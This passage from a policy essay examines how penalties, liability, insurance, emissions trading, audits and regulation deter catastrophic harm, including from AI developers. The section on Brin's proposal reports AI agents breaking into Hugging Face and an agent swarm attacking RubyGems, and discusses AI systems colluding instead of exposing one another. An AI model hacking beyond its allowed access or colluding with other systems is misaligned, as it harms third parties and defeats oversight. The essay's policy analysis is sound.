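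Florida's courts punish people much more harshly from their eighteenth birthday, which allows a test of whether severity deters crime. David Lee and McCrary found that offending fell by only about 2 per cent at that age, and their data rule out a fall of 11 per cent or more. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) studied California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people convicted of two serious crimes with 25 years to life for a third. They found that it reduced felony arrests in that group by 17 to 20 per cent, which is a modest effect for such a large threat. One likely reason is that the extra years of a long sentence lie far in the future, and people who commit crimes on impulse give them little weight. Many also don't expect to get caught.

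Making punishment more certain does not always reduce crime. A court in Hawaii began jailing probationers for a few days immediately after each failed drug test, and a randomised trial there found large falls in drug use and new arrests. A bigger trial in four mainland US counties, reported in 2016, found no overall fall in arrests.

Some of the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime is also evidence for prevention. Nagin points out that an officer standing outside a shop removes the opportunity to rob it, whether or not robbers are later punished. Statistics on police numbers combine this effect with the effect of fearing arrest.

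### Making people pay for accidents

Criminal penalties deal with deliberate acts, but dangerous technology also causes accidents, and here the main incentive is liability. Economists describe the choice that a potential injurer faces with a short formula. If *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm, the injurer who has to compensate every victim will choose *x* to minimise

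*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

This is also the total cost to society, so the level of care that is best for the injurer is also best for society. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

Take a laboratory where an accident would cause $1 million of harm.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
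| $20,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| $40,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $70,000 |

The laboratory should spend $20,000. The next $20,000 would prevent only $10,000 of harm.

A second laboratory, in an old building, would have to spend $80,000 to cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 4 per cent, which is more than the $60,000 in expected harm this would prevent. A regulator who knows only the typical laboratory might order both to reach 4 per cent, at a total cost of $180,000 in safeguards and expected accidents. With no rule and no liability, the total is $200,000. If both are liable, the modern laboratory installs the safeguards, the old one pays for its accidents, and the total is $160,000. Liability applies Hayek's argument about the man on the spot to safety, because it leaves the choice of safeguards to each laboratory, which knows what they would cost in its own building. The court needs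 to know only how much harm occurred and who caused it, and it can find that out after the accident.

The legal rule determines how much information is saved. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whether or not he was careless. Under negligence, he pays only if he took too little care, so the court has to work out what he did and what he should have done. Strict liability also gives him a reason to do less of an activity that is dangerous even when done carefully. Neither rule reveals *p*(*x*). If nobody understands a new technology well enough to estimate the risk, liability gives its developers a reason to investigate, but they may still guess wrong.

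### Insurance

Few firms want to face a $1 million claim alone, so they buy insurance, which replaces an uncertain loss with a yearly premium. The premium covers the expected loss plus the insurer's costs and profit. Ignoring those additions, the modern laboratory would pay $100,000 without safeguards and $40,000 with them. Spending $20,000 on safeguards would therefore cut its premium by $60,000, which gives it a reason to adopt them even though the insurer would pay for an accident.

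Insurance encourages safeguards only if the insurer can see them. In the 1820s Zachariah Allen, a mill owner in Rhode Island, fitted his mill with fire protection and asked his insurer for a discount, which it refused. In 1835 he and other owners founded their own company, which inspected mills and admitted only well-protected ones. If an insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to charge both the same, and the customers lose their reason to take care. Economists call this moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that car insurance increased traffic deaths through this effect. They also found more deaths in states that had reduced drivers' liability for accidents, which is some of the better evidence that liability makes people careful.

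The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers do much to restrain dangerous conduct. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that insurers often lack either the information or the motive to make their customers safer. An insurer can profit from a risky customer if the premium is high enough, and an insurer that pays for safety research can't stop its competitors from using the results.

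### Sulphur dioxide: a central cap and a market beneath it

Governments can also create a price directly. Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages people's lungs. In 1990 the US Congress limited total emissions from power stations and divided the total into allowances of one ton each, which power companies could trade. If one station can remove a ton for $100 and another only for $500, the first can remove an extra ton and sell its allowance for $300, leaving both companies $200 better off. Monitors in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously, and a company that emitted a ton without an allowance owed a $2,000 fine, several times what an allowance usually cost. Companies almost always complied. In Becker's terms, the probability of being caught, *p*, was close to one, so the fine, *F*, did not have to be large.

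Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) that sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, although coal-fired generation rose by 25 per cent. The trading programme also cost much less than industry had predicted. The low cost was partly luck, because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to transport.

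Trading itself saved less than people once expected. An early study forecast savings of $700 to $800 million a year compared with a uniform standard. Ron Chan and colleagues (2018) used data on what power stations did in 2002 to estimate the saving at about $200 million. They also found that trading had increased health damage by about $2.4 billion compared with no trading. Every ton had the same price, so companies had no reason to consider where the smoke went, and stations in the thinly populated West sold allowances to stations in the East, where more people breathed it.

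Congress set the emissions cap in the US sulphur dioxide trading programme, which people often cite as a victory for markets. The companies decided only who would make the cuts and how. The cap eventually fell to 8.95 million tons, about half of what power stations had emitted in 1980. A cap of this kind suits harms that society can tolerate in some quantity, such as pollution, but not releases of smallpox.

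### Rivals who expose one another

Brin's reciprocal accountability relies less on a government to set the penalty. If a company inflates its profits, a short seller, who has bet that its shares will fall, wants to prove it. He must be independent of the company, because an employee of its chairman would keep quiet. He needs information, such as published accounts that he can compare with sales in the company's shops, and a reward, which he gets when the share price collapses. Rules must also stop him from profiting from a forged document and stop the company from having him arrested for telling the truth. Brin (2026) sees the same competition among lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists.

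His claim that most detection of errors is mutual has some support in the case of fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, journalists 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, only 7 per cent. Rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. In health care, where the law gives whistleblowers a share of any money the government recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent elsewhere.

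But these are only the frauds that came to light. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new and more suspicious auditors. The same economists later used this change to estimate how much fraud had stayed hidden, and concluded that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Investors can tolerate that rate because most frauds do limited damage and the fear of exposure presumably prevents others. The rate also comes from one of the most closely watched activities in the world, with professional critics and large rewards for finding wrongdoing.

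### Brin's proposal for AI

Brin's plan to reward AI systems for exposing one another starts with giving each system a registered identity tied to a particular piece of physical hardware. He proposed this in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for Wired. People, firms and other AI systems would refuse to deal with any system that could not prove its identity.

The registration gives a program a fixed identity, so that it can be fined or lose its reputation. Without one, it could escape both penalties by copying itself under a new name. Brin wants enough different systems, with enough to gain from catching the bad ones, that no single system can get away with much. He is not trying to make every system good. Somebody still has to run the register and decide which accusations are true, and a criminal running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has no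 need to register unless the boycott really hurts him.

But the systems might collude, and Brin worries about this himself. He thinks AI systems will easily understand how to divide into independent units but may struggle to keep those units separate enough to compete sincerely. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), even very simple pricing algorithms that could not communicate learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any rival that undercut them.

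More capable systems may already have cooperated in real attacks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The paper also reports that independent researchers linked a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and that OpenAI is investigating. Brin could fairly reply that these agents came from one company and had nothing to gain by informing on each other. But this shows how much his plan depends on real separation between systems, which a handful of developers using similar data and methods may not provide.

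Rewards for betrayal can break up a conspiracy. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses before an investigation begins, and Nathan Miller (2009) found evidence that this helped detect and deter cartels. Nobody has yet tried the same approach at scale on AI systems, but it might work if their designers can find a reward that the systems value more than what they gain by conspiring.

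### Liability for AI developers

The most developed plan to use liability against large AI risks comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answered three authors who thought lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two weaknesses in current American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits.

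Weil would make developers strictly liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supports strict liability in a model bill, arguing that a victim can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Weil would also require insurance, and by February 2026 he was proposing that the amount rise with an AI model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

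Punitive damages are the more original part of Weil's proposal. No firm or insurer could pay for a disaster that killed a million people, so the prospect of being sued for one does little to make developers more careful. Weil would have courts impose punitive damages earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the risk. Suppose an AI system causes $100 million of harm, and the same carelessness had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, so the court would add roughly that amount to the award.

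In a discussion of his liability proposal, Weil accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. He answers that damages should be highest for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also do most to reduce that risk. Judges would find this hard to apply, because they would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, from a technology that its own developers don't fully understand. Ordinary strict liability is attractive because a court has to measure only the harm that happened.

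Legislators have proposed several ways to hold AI developers liable for harm. A New York bill, which was in committee in January 2026, would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the models (BillTrack50, *NY A08833*, 2025). In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers over defective products (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*). Another Senate bill, announced in October 2026, would make developers liable for their agents' hacking if they knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable precautions. This liability would be criminal as well as civil (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The same month, Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill to make it easier for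 third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

Laws and contracts can also weaken these incentives. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue over harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The limit would apply if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. For a developer who was careless but not reckless, that would set *h* close to zero for the largest accidents. Contracts can shift the cost to customers. Dickinson Wright cite one large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, although those customers can do little to make the model safer.

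### Audits

More has happened with audits, which give courts, insurers and rivals the information they need. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require them, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, covers developers of the most advanced models but requires audits only of those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

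A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit. By Becker's condition, it will not deter a developer who expects to gain much more by hiding a problem. The audits may matter more if their findings reach customers, insurers or a jury. But they test compliance with the law, so a developer could presumably pass by fully following a weak safety plan.

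California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can use a good audit in its defence, but the audit doesn't make it immune. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported.

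SB 813 lets the developer pay its auditor at market rates, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the rule may not be enough. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and auditors regularly reported figures just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

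At the federal level, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. It asks each company to have internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and an independent board committee to follow up the findings. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, sets no standards for auditors and does not require the companies to publish the results. Outsiders can't expose problems in results they haven't seen, so the accord alone does little for reciprocal accountability. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

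A federal law could soon replace some of the state rules. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require regular reviews by registered outside evaluators and override some state laws on the same subject, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but what they would do about AI was still unclear at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The first compulsory audits are more than a year away, so there is no evidence yet on whether they make AI developers more careful.

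## Where incentives stop working

A firm has reason to be careful if it expects to pay for the harm it causes. It usually expects to pay for ordinary accidents, and a court can leave the choice of safeguards to the people who know most about them. The expectation weakens when the harm far exceeds the value of everything the firm owns, or when nobody can tell who caused it.

### Liability or regulation

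The economist Steven Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that a government's choice between relying on lawsuits and telling people what precautions to take should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the person or firm causing the harm could pay for it, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

People often know more than a regulator about the risks they create, which is a reason to prefer liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of a man who cuts down a tree in his garden and hits the neighbour's garage. No regulator could know much about that tree or that garage. But the state may know more than a private person when the danger takes an epidemiologist or an ecologist to understand. Other dangers, such as driving fast past a school,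 are as obvious to a regulator as to anyone else.

The case for regulation is stronger when a single accident, such as a dam collapse or a hotel fire, could bankrupt the person responsible, who then couldn't pay for all the harm. It is also stronger when a lawsuit is unlikely. A patient with lung cancer may never learn whether his workplace caused it, and if a factory does a little damage to each of a million people, perhaps none of them will think it worth suing. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so a laboratory that did start a pandemic might well never be held liable.

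Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts have to act only after an accident, whereas inspectors usually check compliance whether or not anyone has come to harm. If careful firms never had accidents, the threat of a lawsuit would keep them careful without any trials. This advantage matters less as accidents get worse, because the wages of a few hundred inspectors are small compared with the cost of a pandemic.

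Shavell thinks that real legal systems roughly follow these considerations, leaving trees and garages to the courts but regulating explosives and drugs. He adds that interest groups also influence the choice.

### How a small firm sees a large disaster

Shavell's model changes one term in the basic account of liability, in which an injurer weighs spending on care against the harm he expects to pay for. If the harm is *h*, his assets are *y* and the chance that someone successfully sues him is *q*, he behaves as if the harm were

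*q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two amounts. He can't lose more than he has, and he may not lose even that.

A firm with $50 million in assets that could cause $10 billion of harm, and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, will act as if the harm were 0.5 × $50 million, or $25 million, which is 0.25 per cent of the actual harm. Even if better detection made a lawsuit certain, the firm would act as if the harm were $50 million, or 0.5 per cent. If the possible harm rose from $10 billion to $100 billion, the firm would not change its behaviour, because the most it could lose would still be $50 million.

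The effect of this on safety depends on how well precautions work. In Shavell's numerical example, each extra dollar spent on care cuts the remaining chance of an accident by the same proportion. An injurer then chooses a level of care that makes the chance of an accident inversely proportional to the harm he considers. A firm that considers only 1/400 of the harm will leave the chance of disaster 400 times as high as it should be.

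Regulation avoids this problem because, in the model, a firm has to meet the standard before it may operate, however little money it has. But the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, and so has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that suits the average firm, which is too strict for the safe firms and too lax for the dangerous ones.

Shavell illustrates the choice with firms that would each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident, spread evenly across that range. If regulation were used without liability, the regulator would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows the results for three combinations of assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

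| Assets | Chance of lawsuit | Better policy if used alone | Best standard when combined with liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

When firms have $80,000 or $70,000 in assets, regulation and liability together do better than either alone. The regulator can set a fairly low standard, which makes the least dangerous firms take some care, and the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms go beyond it. Shavell proves that this holds generally when liability's incentives are weakened, but not too much. He notes that most risky activities are subject to both policies, and that complying with regulations does not usually protect a firm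 from being sued.

When firms have $60,000 and face an even chance of a lawsuit, liability adds nothing, because no firm finds it worthwhile to exceed the standard. The most dangerous of these firms still acts as if it would pay for 30 per cent of the harm, compared with a quarter of one per cent for the firm facing a $10 billion disaster. For catastrophic accidents, Shavell's model therefore points towards relying almost entirely on regulation, although his result is often quoted as a case for using liability and regulation together.

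He also considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that firms don't, and who can't easily explain it to them. In the version of the example with $80,000 in assets, the best combined standard rises from $70 to $81 if the danger is greater than firms believe, and falls to zero if it is smaller. A government with secret intelligence about a weapons programme might be in this position. But with a new technology, the developers often know more than the government, and sometimes neither knows much.

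### What can be done about firms that can't pay

Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they can't pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such people have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up dangerous activities. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because its loss couldn't exceed $100 million.

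Insurance may not fill the gap, because people who could cause more harm than they can pay for have less reason to buy it. If a man with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims, so he may sensibly decide to buy no insurance.

Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. The company then pays for the expected harm through its premium, so it has a reason not to build the plant if the risk outweighs the savings. But compulsory insurance can also make the plant less safe. Suppose the company has $200 million and must buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company no longer risks its own $200 million by training them badly. Insurance also has a limit, because no insurer could pay for an accident that killed a million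 people.

A government could instead admit only rich firms to a dangerous business, but Shavell objects that this would exclude some firms for no good reason. For example, a chemical plant might have a small chance of doing several million dollars of damage, with an expected cost of about $100,000. A company that could easily afford the $100,000 may not have the millions. Courts can also make parent companies or shareholders liable, which helps if those owners have money and can control what the firm does.

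Weil's plan for AI developers relies on strict liability. But Shavell shows that negligence gives a judgment-proof injurer a stronger reason to take care, because an injurer who was careful enough owes nothing. Suppose the laboratory that can spend $20,000 to cut the chance of a $1 million accident from 10 to 4 per cent has only $300,000. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $30,000 if it does nothing and $32,000 if it takes care, including the $20,000 for precautions, so it does nothing. Under negligence, it takes care, because the $20,000 also frees it from liability. With less than $200,000, it would not take care under either rule. And a court can apply the negligence rule well only if it knows what precautions the laboratory should have taken, which is especially hard to know for a new technology.

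Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, object to the argument that governments regulate because injurers can't pay. If that were the reason, one would expect governments to concentrate on small firms, yet they often regulate large ones with plenty of money and insurance. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that governments regulate because courts make mistakes, and the risk of an undeserved verdict may stop a careful company from developing a vaccine that would benefit many people. A regulator who approves the product in advance can remove that risk, and in some cases the approval should protect the company from lawsuits altogether.

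They are probably right that inability to pay doesn't explain most existing regulation. But a firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it could do, and no firm could pay for a large enough disaster. Their argument for protecting approved companies is also much weaker in such cases. If the regulator sometimes approves unsafe designs by mistake, their model supports full protection only where an unsafe design without precautions would still do more good than harm.

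### Punishing the conduct instead of the harm

A government can often deal with judgment-proof firms without blocking their activities, by penalising dangerous conduct before it causes harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, explains why these penalties can be much smaller than penalties imposed after harm. Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of $50 and has a 10 per cent chance of doing $1,000 of harm. If he pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters him only if he has at least $500 to lose. If he is sure to be caught, a $100 fine for the act itself deters him as long as he has at least $50.

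The difference becomes very large for disasters. Suppose the firm with $50 million could install a containment system for $1 million a year, and that without it the $10 billion accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the system is well worth having. But the firm's expected loss from a lawsuit is only a thousandth of $25 million, or $25,000 a year, so it won't install the system. A $10 million fine for operating without the system, which the firm could afford to pay, would make installing it the cheaper choice even if inspectors caught only one offender in five.

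No company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits afterwards can't prevent one. Other incentives can still work, such as fines for unsafe conduct, if inspectors can see the conduct and know that it is unsafe, and if the firm cares about its money.

Where sanctions don't work, Shavell favours prevention. If it is hard to catch people who pollute a reservoir, the best policy may be to fence off the reservoir, which could also be cheaper than posting guards. But prevention can be far too expensive, as it would be to put a police officer in every car to stop bad driving. Prevention also requires the authority to decide in advance which acts to block. If the police don't know which gun owners will threaten somebody, they can either stop everyone from carrying a gun or wait until someone draws one.

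### People who want the harm

In all these models, the harm is an unwanted by-product. The factory owner wants to make paint, and he would be glad if the waste disappeared. A man who wants to start an epidemic spends money to make the disaster more likely, and the larger *h* is, the more he values success. Making lawsuits more certain or insurance compulsory does not deter him, though a large enough penalty might if he wanted to enjoy his life afterwards.

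Most penalties won't deter an attacker who expects to die, because he won't be alive to suffer them. States have sometimes punished attackers' families, which may deter a few people, but most legal systems reject this practice because the relatives have done nothing wrong. The chance of failing can also deter someone willing to die, because few people want to die for nothing. This deterrent depends on defences being good enough to stop him, so it is a by-product of prevention.

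Penalties also stop working when the harm would destroy the institutions that impose them, because no court would be left to hear a lawsuit. A developer of a dangerous technology would still have a strong reason to be careful, since he would die along with everybody else, but his own death is a tiny part of the harm. A founder who considers only the risk to himself might accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in return for an enormous fortune, much as some people climb dangerous mountains. If the same accident would kill eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800,000.

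Nobody could learn from such a disaster either. Under liability, the state can use an accident as evidence that an activity was dangerous, instead of judging every activity in advance. Insurers similarly use past claims to set premiums. Both methods depend on people having survived the earlier accidents. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after smaller accidents gets around this problem only if similar, smaller accidents happen before the catastrophe, and with a new pathogen they might not.

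### Prices and thresholds

Taxes avoid some of these difficulties, because polluters pay as they pollute. But a government has to set a tax before it knows what harm the pollution will do or what reducing it will cost, whereas a court setting damages knows how much harm has occurred. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked whether a government with this uncertainty should set a price on pollution or fix the amount allowed.

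Suppose it wants a factory to remove waste from a river, and the cost turns out higher than expected. Under a tax, the factory will remove less waste than the government wanted. Under a fixed requirement, it will remove the same amount at a greater cost. Neither result is ideal. Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

Here *C*″ is how fast the cost of removing one more tonne rises as the factory removes more. *B*″ is how fast the benefit of removing one more tonne changes, and it is negative because the first tonnes removed usually do the most good. *σ*² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of one more tonne. A price is better if *C*″ is larger than the size of *B*″, and a fixed quantity is better if *C*″ is smaller. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice more important but does not change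 which option is better.

In a hypothetical river, each tonne of waste removed costs $2 more than the last, and the government's estimate of that cost is typically off by $10. If the benefit of removal declines gently, each tonne removed brings $0.50 less benefit than the one before. Near a threshold, such as the point where a little more waste would make the river unfit for swimming, each tonne brings $20 less.

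| Case | Best response if costs are $10 higher | Response to a tax | Response to a fixed quantity | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Remove 4 tonnes less | 5 tonnes less | No change | $18.75 |
| Threshold | Remove about half a tonne less | 5 tonnes less | No change | −$225 |

In both cases the tax makes the factory remove five tonnes less than planned. The last planned tonne now costs $10 more to remove than the tax on it. The tonne before it costs $8 more, and the gap closes after five tonnes. Removing five tonnes less is nearly right in the gentle case, but near the threshold the shortfall is far too large. As the threshold gets sharper, the loss from using a tax grows without limit.

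Weitzman's most extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would be efficient, but too few aircraft might turn up, and people would die. He insists there is no general reason to prefer either prices or quantities, but he thinks planners will often choose quantities because prices are more likely to lead to very bad mistakes.

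Several qualifications favour prices. A price automatically shifts the work to firms that can do it cheaply, an advantage that grows with the number of independent firms. A cap with tradable permits, as in the American sulphur dioxide programme, gets much of this benefit while still fixing the total. The formula is only an approximation near the target. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that when pollution crosses borders and governments' uncertainties are independent, each government's best choice still follows the same rule, based on its own costs and benefits. The combined result of those choices may not be best for the world.

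Weitzman's rule helps a government choose between a tax and a quantity limit for firms that will comply with either. It helps to explain why the world limits stocks of smallpox virus to two laboratories, one American and one Russian, instead of selling permits to anyone who can pay. Near a threshold beyond which harm rises sharply, fixing the quantity is clearly better. But the rule doesn't help with people who won't comply. An attacker who makes the virus in secret can ignore a quota as easily as he can evade a tax.

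### Average conduct and the worst actor

Some harms depend on what people do on average. The air in a city gets cleaner if most drivers buy cleaner cars, even if a few keep their old diesels. Other harms depend on whoever behaves worst. If every household on a low island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch, and the other households gain nothing by building theirs higher.

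The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case when he analysed it in 1983. In the notation of Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the protection available to everyone is

*X* = min *xᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is what person *i* contributes. With clean air, *X* is closer to the sum of the contributions.

Voluntary cooperation should do well in the weakest-link case. When contributions are added together, each person can leave the work to others, but on the island, a household that neglects its wall floods itself along with everybody else. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found in experiments that people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule, as the theory predicts.

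This helps with dangers that everyone wants to avoid, and may partly explain why biologists who feared an accident could agree on a pause in 1974. But it depends on every household wanting to stay dry. If one wants the island to flood, the weakest-link rule lets it drown everybody, however good its neighbours' incentives are.

The same structure makes it hard to improve safety by strengthening incentives for everyone. Imagine 1,000 laboratories, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. At least one catastrophe a year is then almost certain. Now suppose that liability and fines persuade 990 of them to cut their risk to 0.01 per cent, while ten take no notice. The average risk per laboratory falls by 98 per cent, which would be a great success for a pollution policy, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 18 per cent a year. If the 990 then cut their remaining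 risk by nine-tenths, the chance falls only to about 10 per cent. Almost all the remaining danger comes from the ten, so the useful next step is to find them.

Whether a harm depends on average behaviour or on the worst actor can change. A single arsonist could burn down a city built of wood, but in a city with brick buildings and good fire brigades, arson is one crime among many. Better defences can therefore turn a harm that depends on the worst actor back into one that incentives can manage, and new weapons can do the opposite.

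### When incentives alone are not enough

Incentives alone fail to stop careless or greedy people if the possible harm exceeds anything they or their insurers could pay and nobody can recognise their dangerous conduct before the harm occurs. If inspectors can recognise it, fines may be enough. Incentives alone also fail against malevolent people if one success would do intolerable damage and at least one person able to cause it can't be deterred. Fines don't help in that case, even if the conduct is easy to see. The dispute over "small kills all" is mostly about malevolent people, but careless people may well be more numerous.

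The facts that make incentives fail often weaken central prevention too. If a laboratory can do dangerous work without inspectors noticing, an agency with the power to forbid the work won't notice it either. If regulators understand a technology too poorly to say which precautions a firm should have taken, they will also struggle to decide which experiments to block. In Shavell's model, regulation works because every firm has to meet the standard before it can operate, but that condition doesn't hold for somebody who builds a weapon in a rented garage without applying for permission.

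Prevention can compare well with an incentive that has failed and still be inadequate. Suppose penalties deter 90 of 100 would-be attackers, and the other ten each try once. If an authority has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, there is still a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the authority has to stop 999 attempts in 1,000. If penalties had deterred nobody, it would have to stop 9,999 in 10,000. Prevention therefore still needs incentives, even though they aren't enough on their own. Whether prevention can work well enough depends on what an attacker needs, how long he takes and whether there is a point at which the authority can block him.

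## How technology enlarges the harm a small group can do

The more people try to cause a catastrophe, the more reliable prevention has to be. Nobody knows how many will try, but the number depends on how many people are able to cause one and what share of them want to. Technology mainly changes how many are able. In 1900, for example, a man who hated all of humanity could shoot only a few strangers before somebody stopped him.

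In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether scientists will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap recipe that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of one today but thinks someone will probably find one if research continues as it does now. An atomic bomb doesn't qualify, because making one is a large undertaking that requires special materials. The Foresight Institute contrasts the bomb with technologies that are getting cheaper and use more ordinary materials, such as DNA manufacturing.

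### The arithmetic of many capable people

Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them attempts it with probability *p* in any year, independently of the others. Over *T* years the expected number of attempts is *NpT*, and the chance of at least one is about

1 − e^(−*NpT*)

If an authority stops a share *s* of attempts, the expected number of successes is *NpT*(1 − *s*). This number must be below about 0.01 to keep the chance of any success below 1 per cent. In the table, *p* is one in ten million and *T* is 30 years.

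| People able to do it | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Share of attempts to stop for a risk under 1% | Risk if the authority stops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% | None | 0.015% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 67% | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 97% | 1.5% |
| 1 million | 3 | 95% | 99.7% | 14% |
| 10 million | 30 | Almost 100% | 99.97% | 78% |

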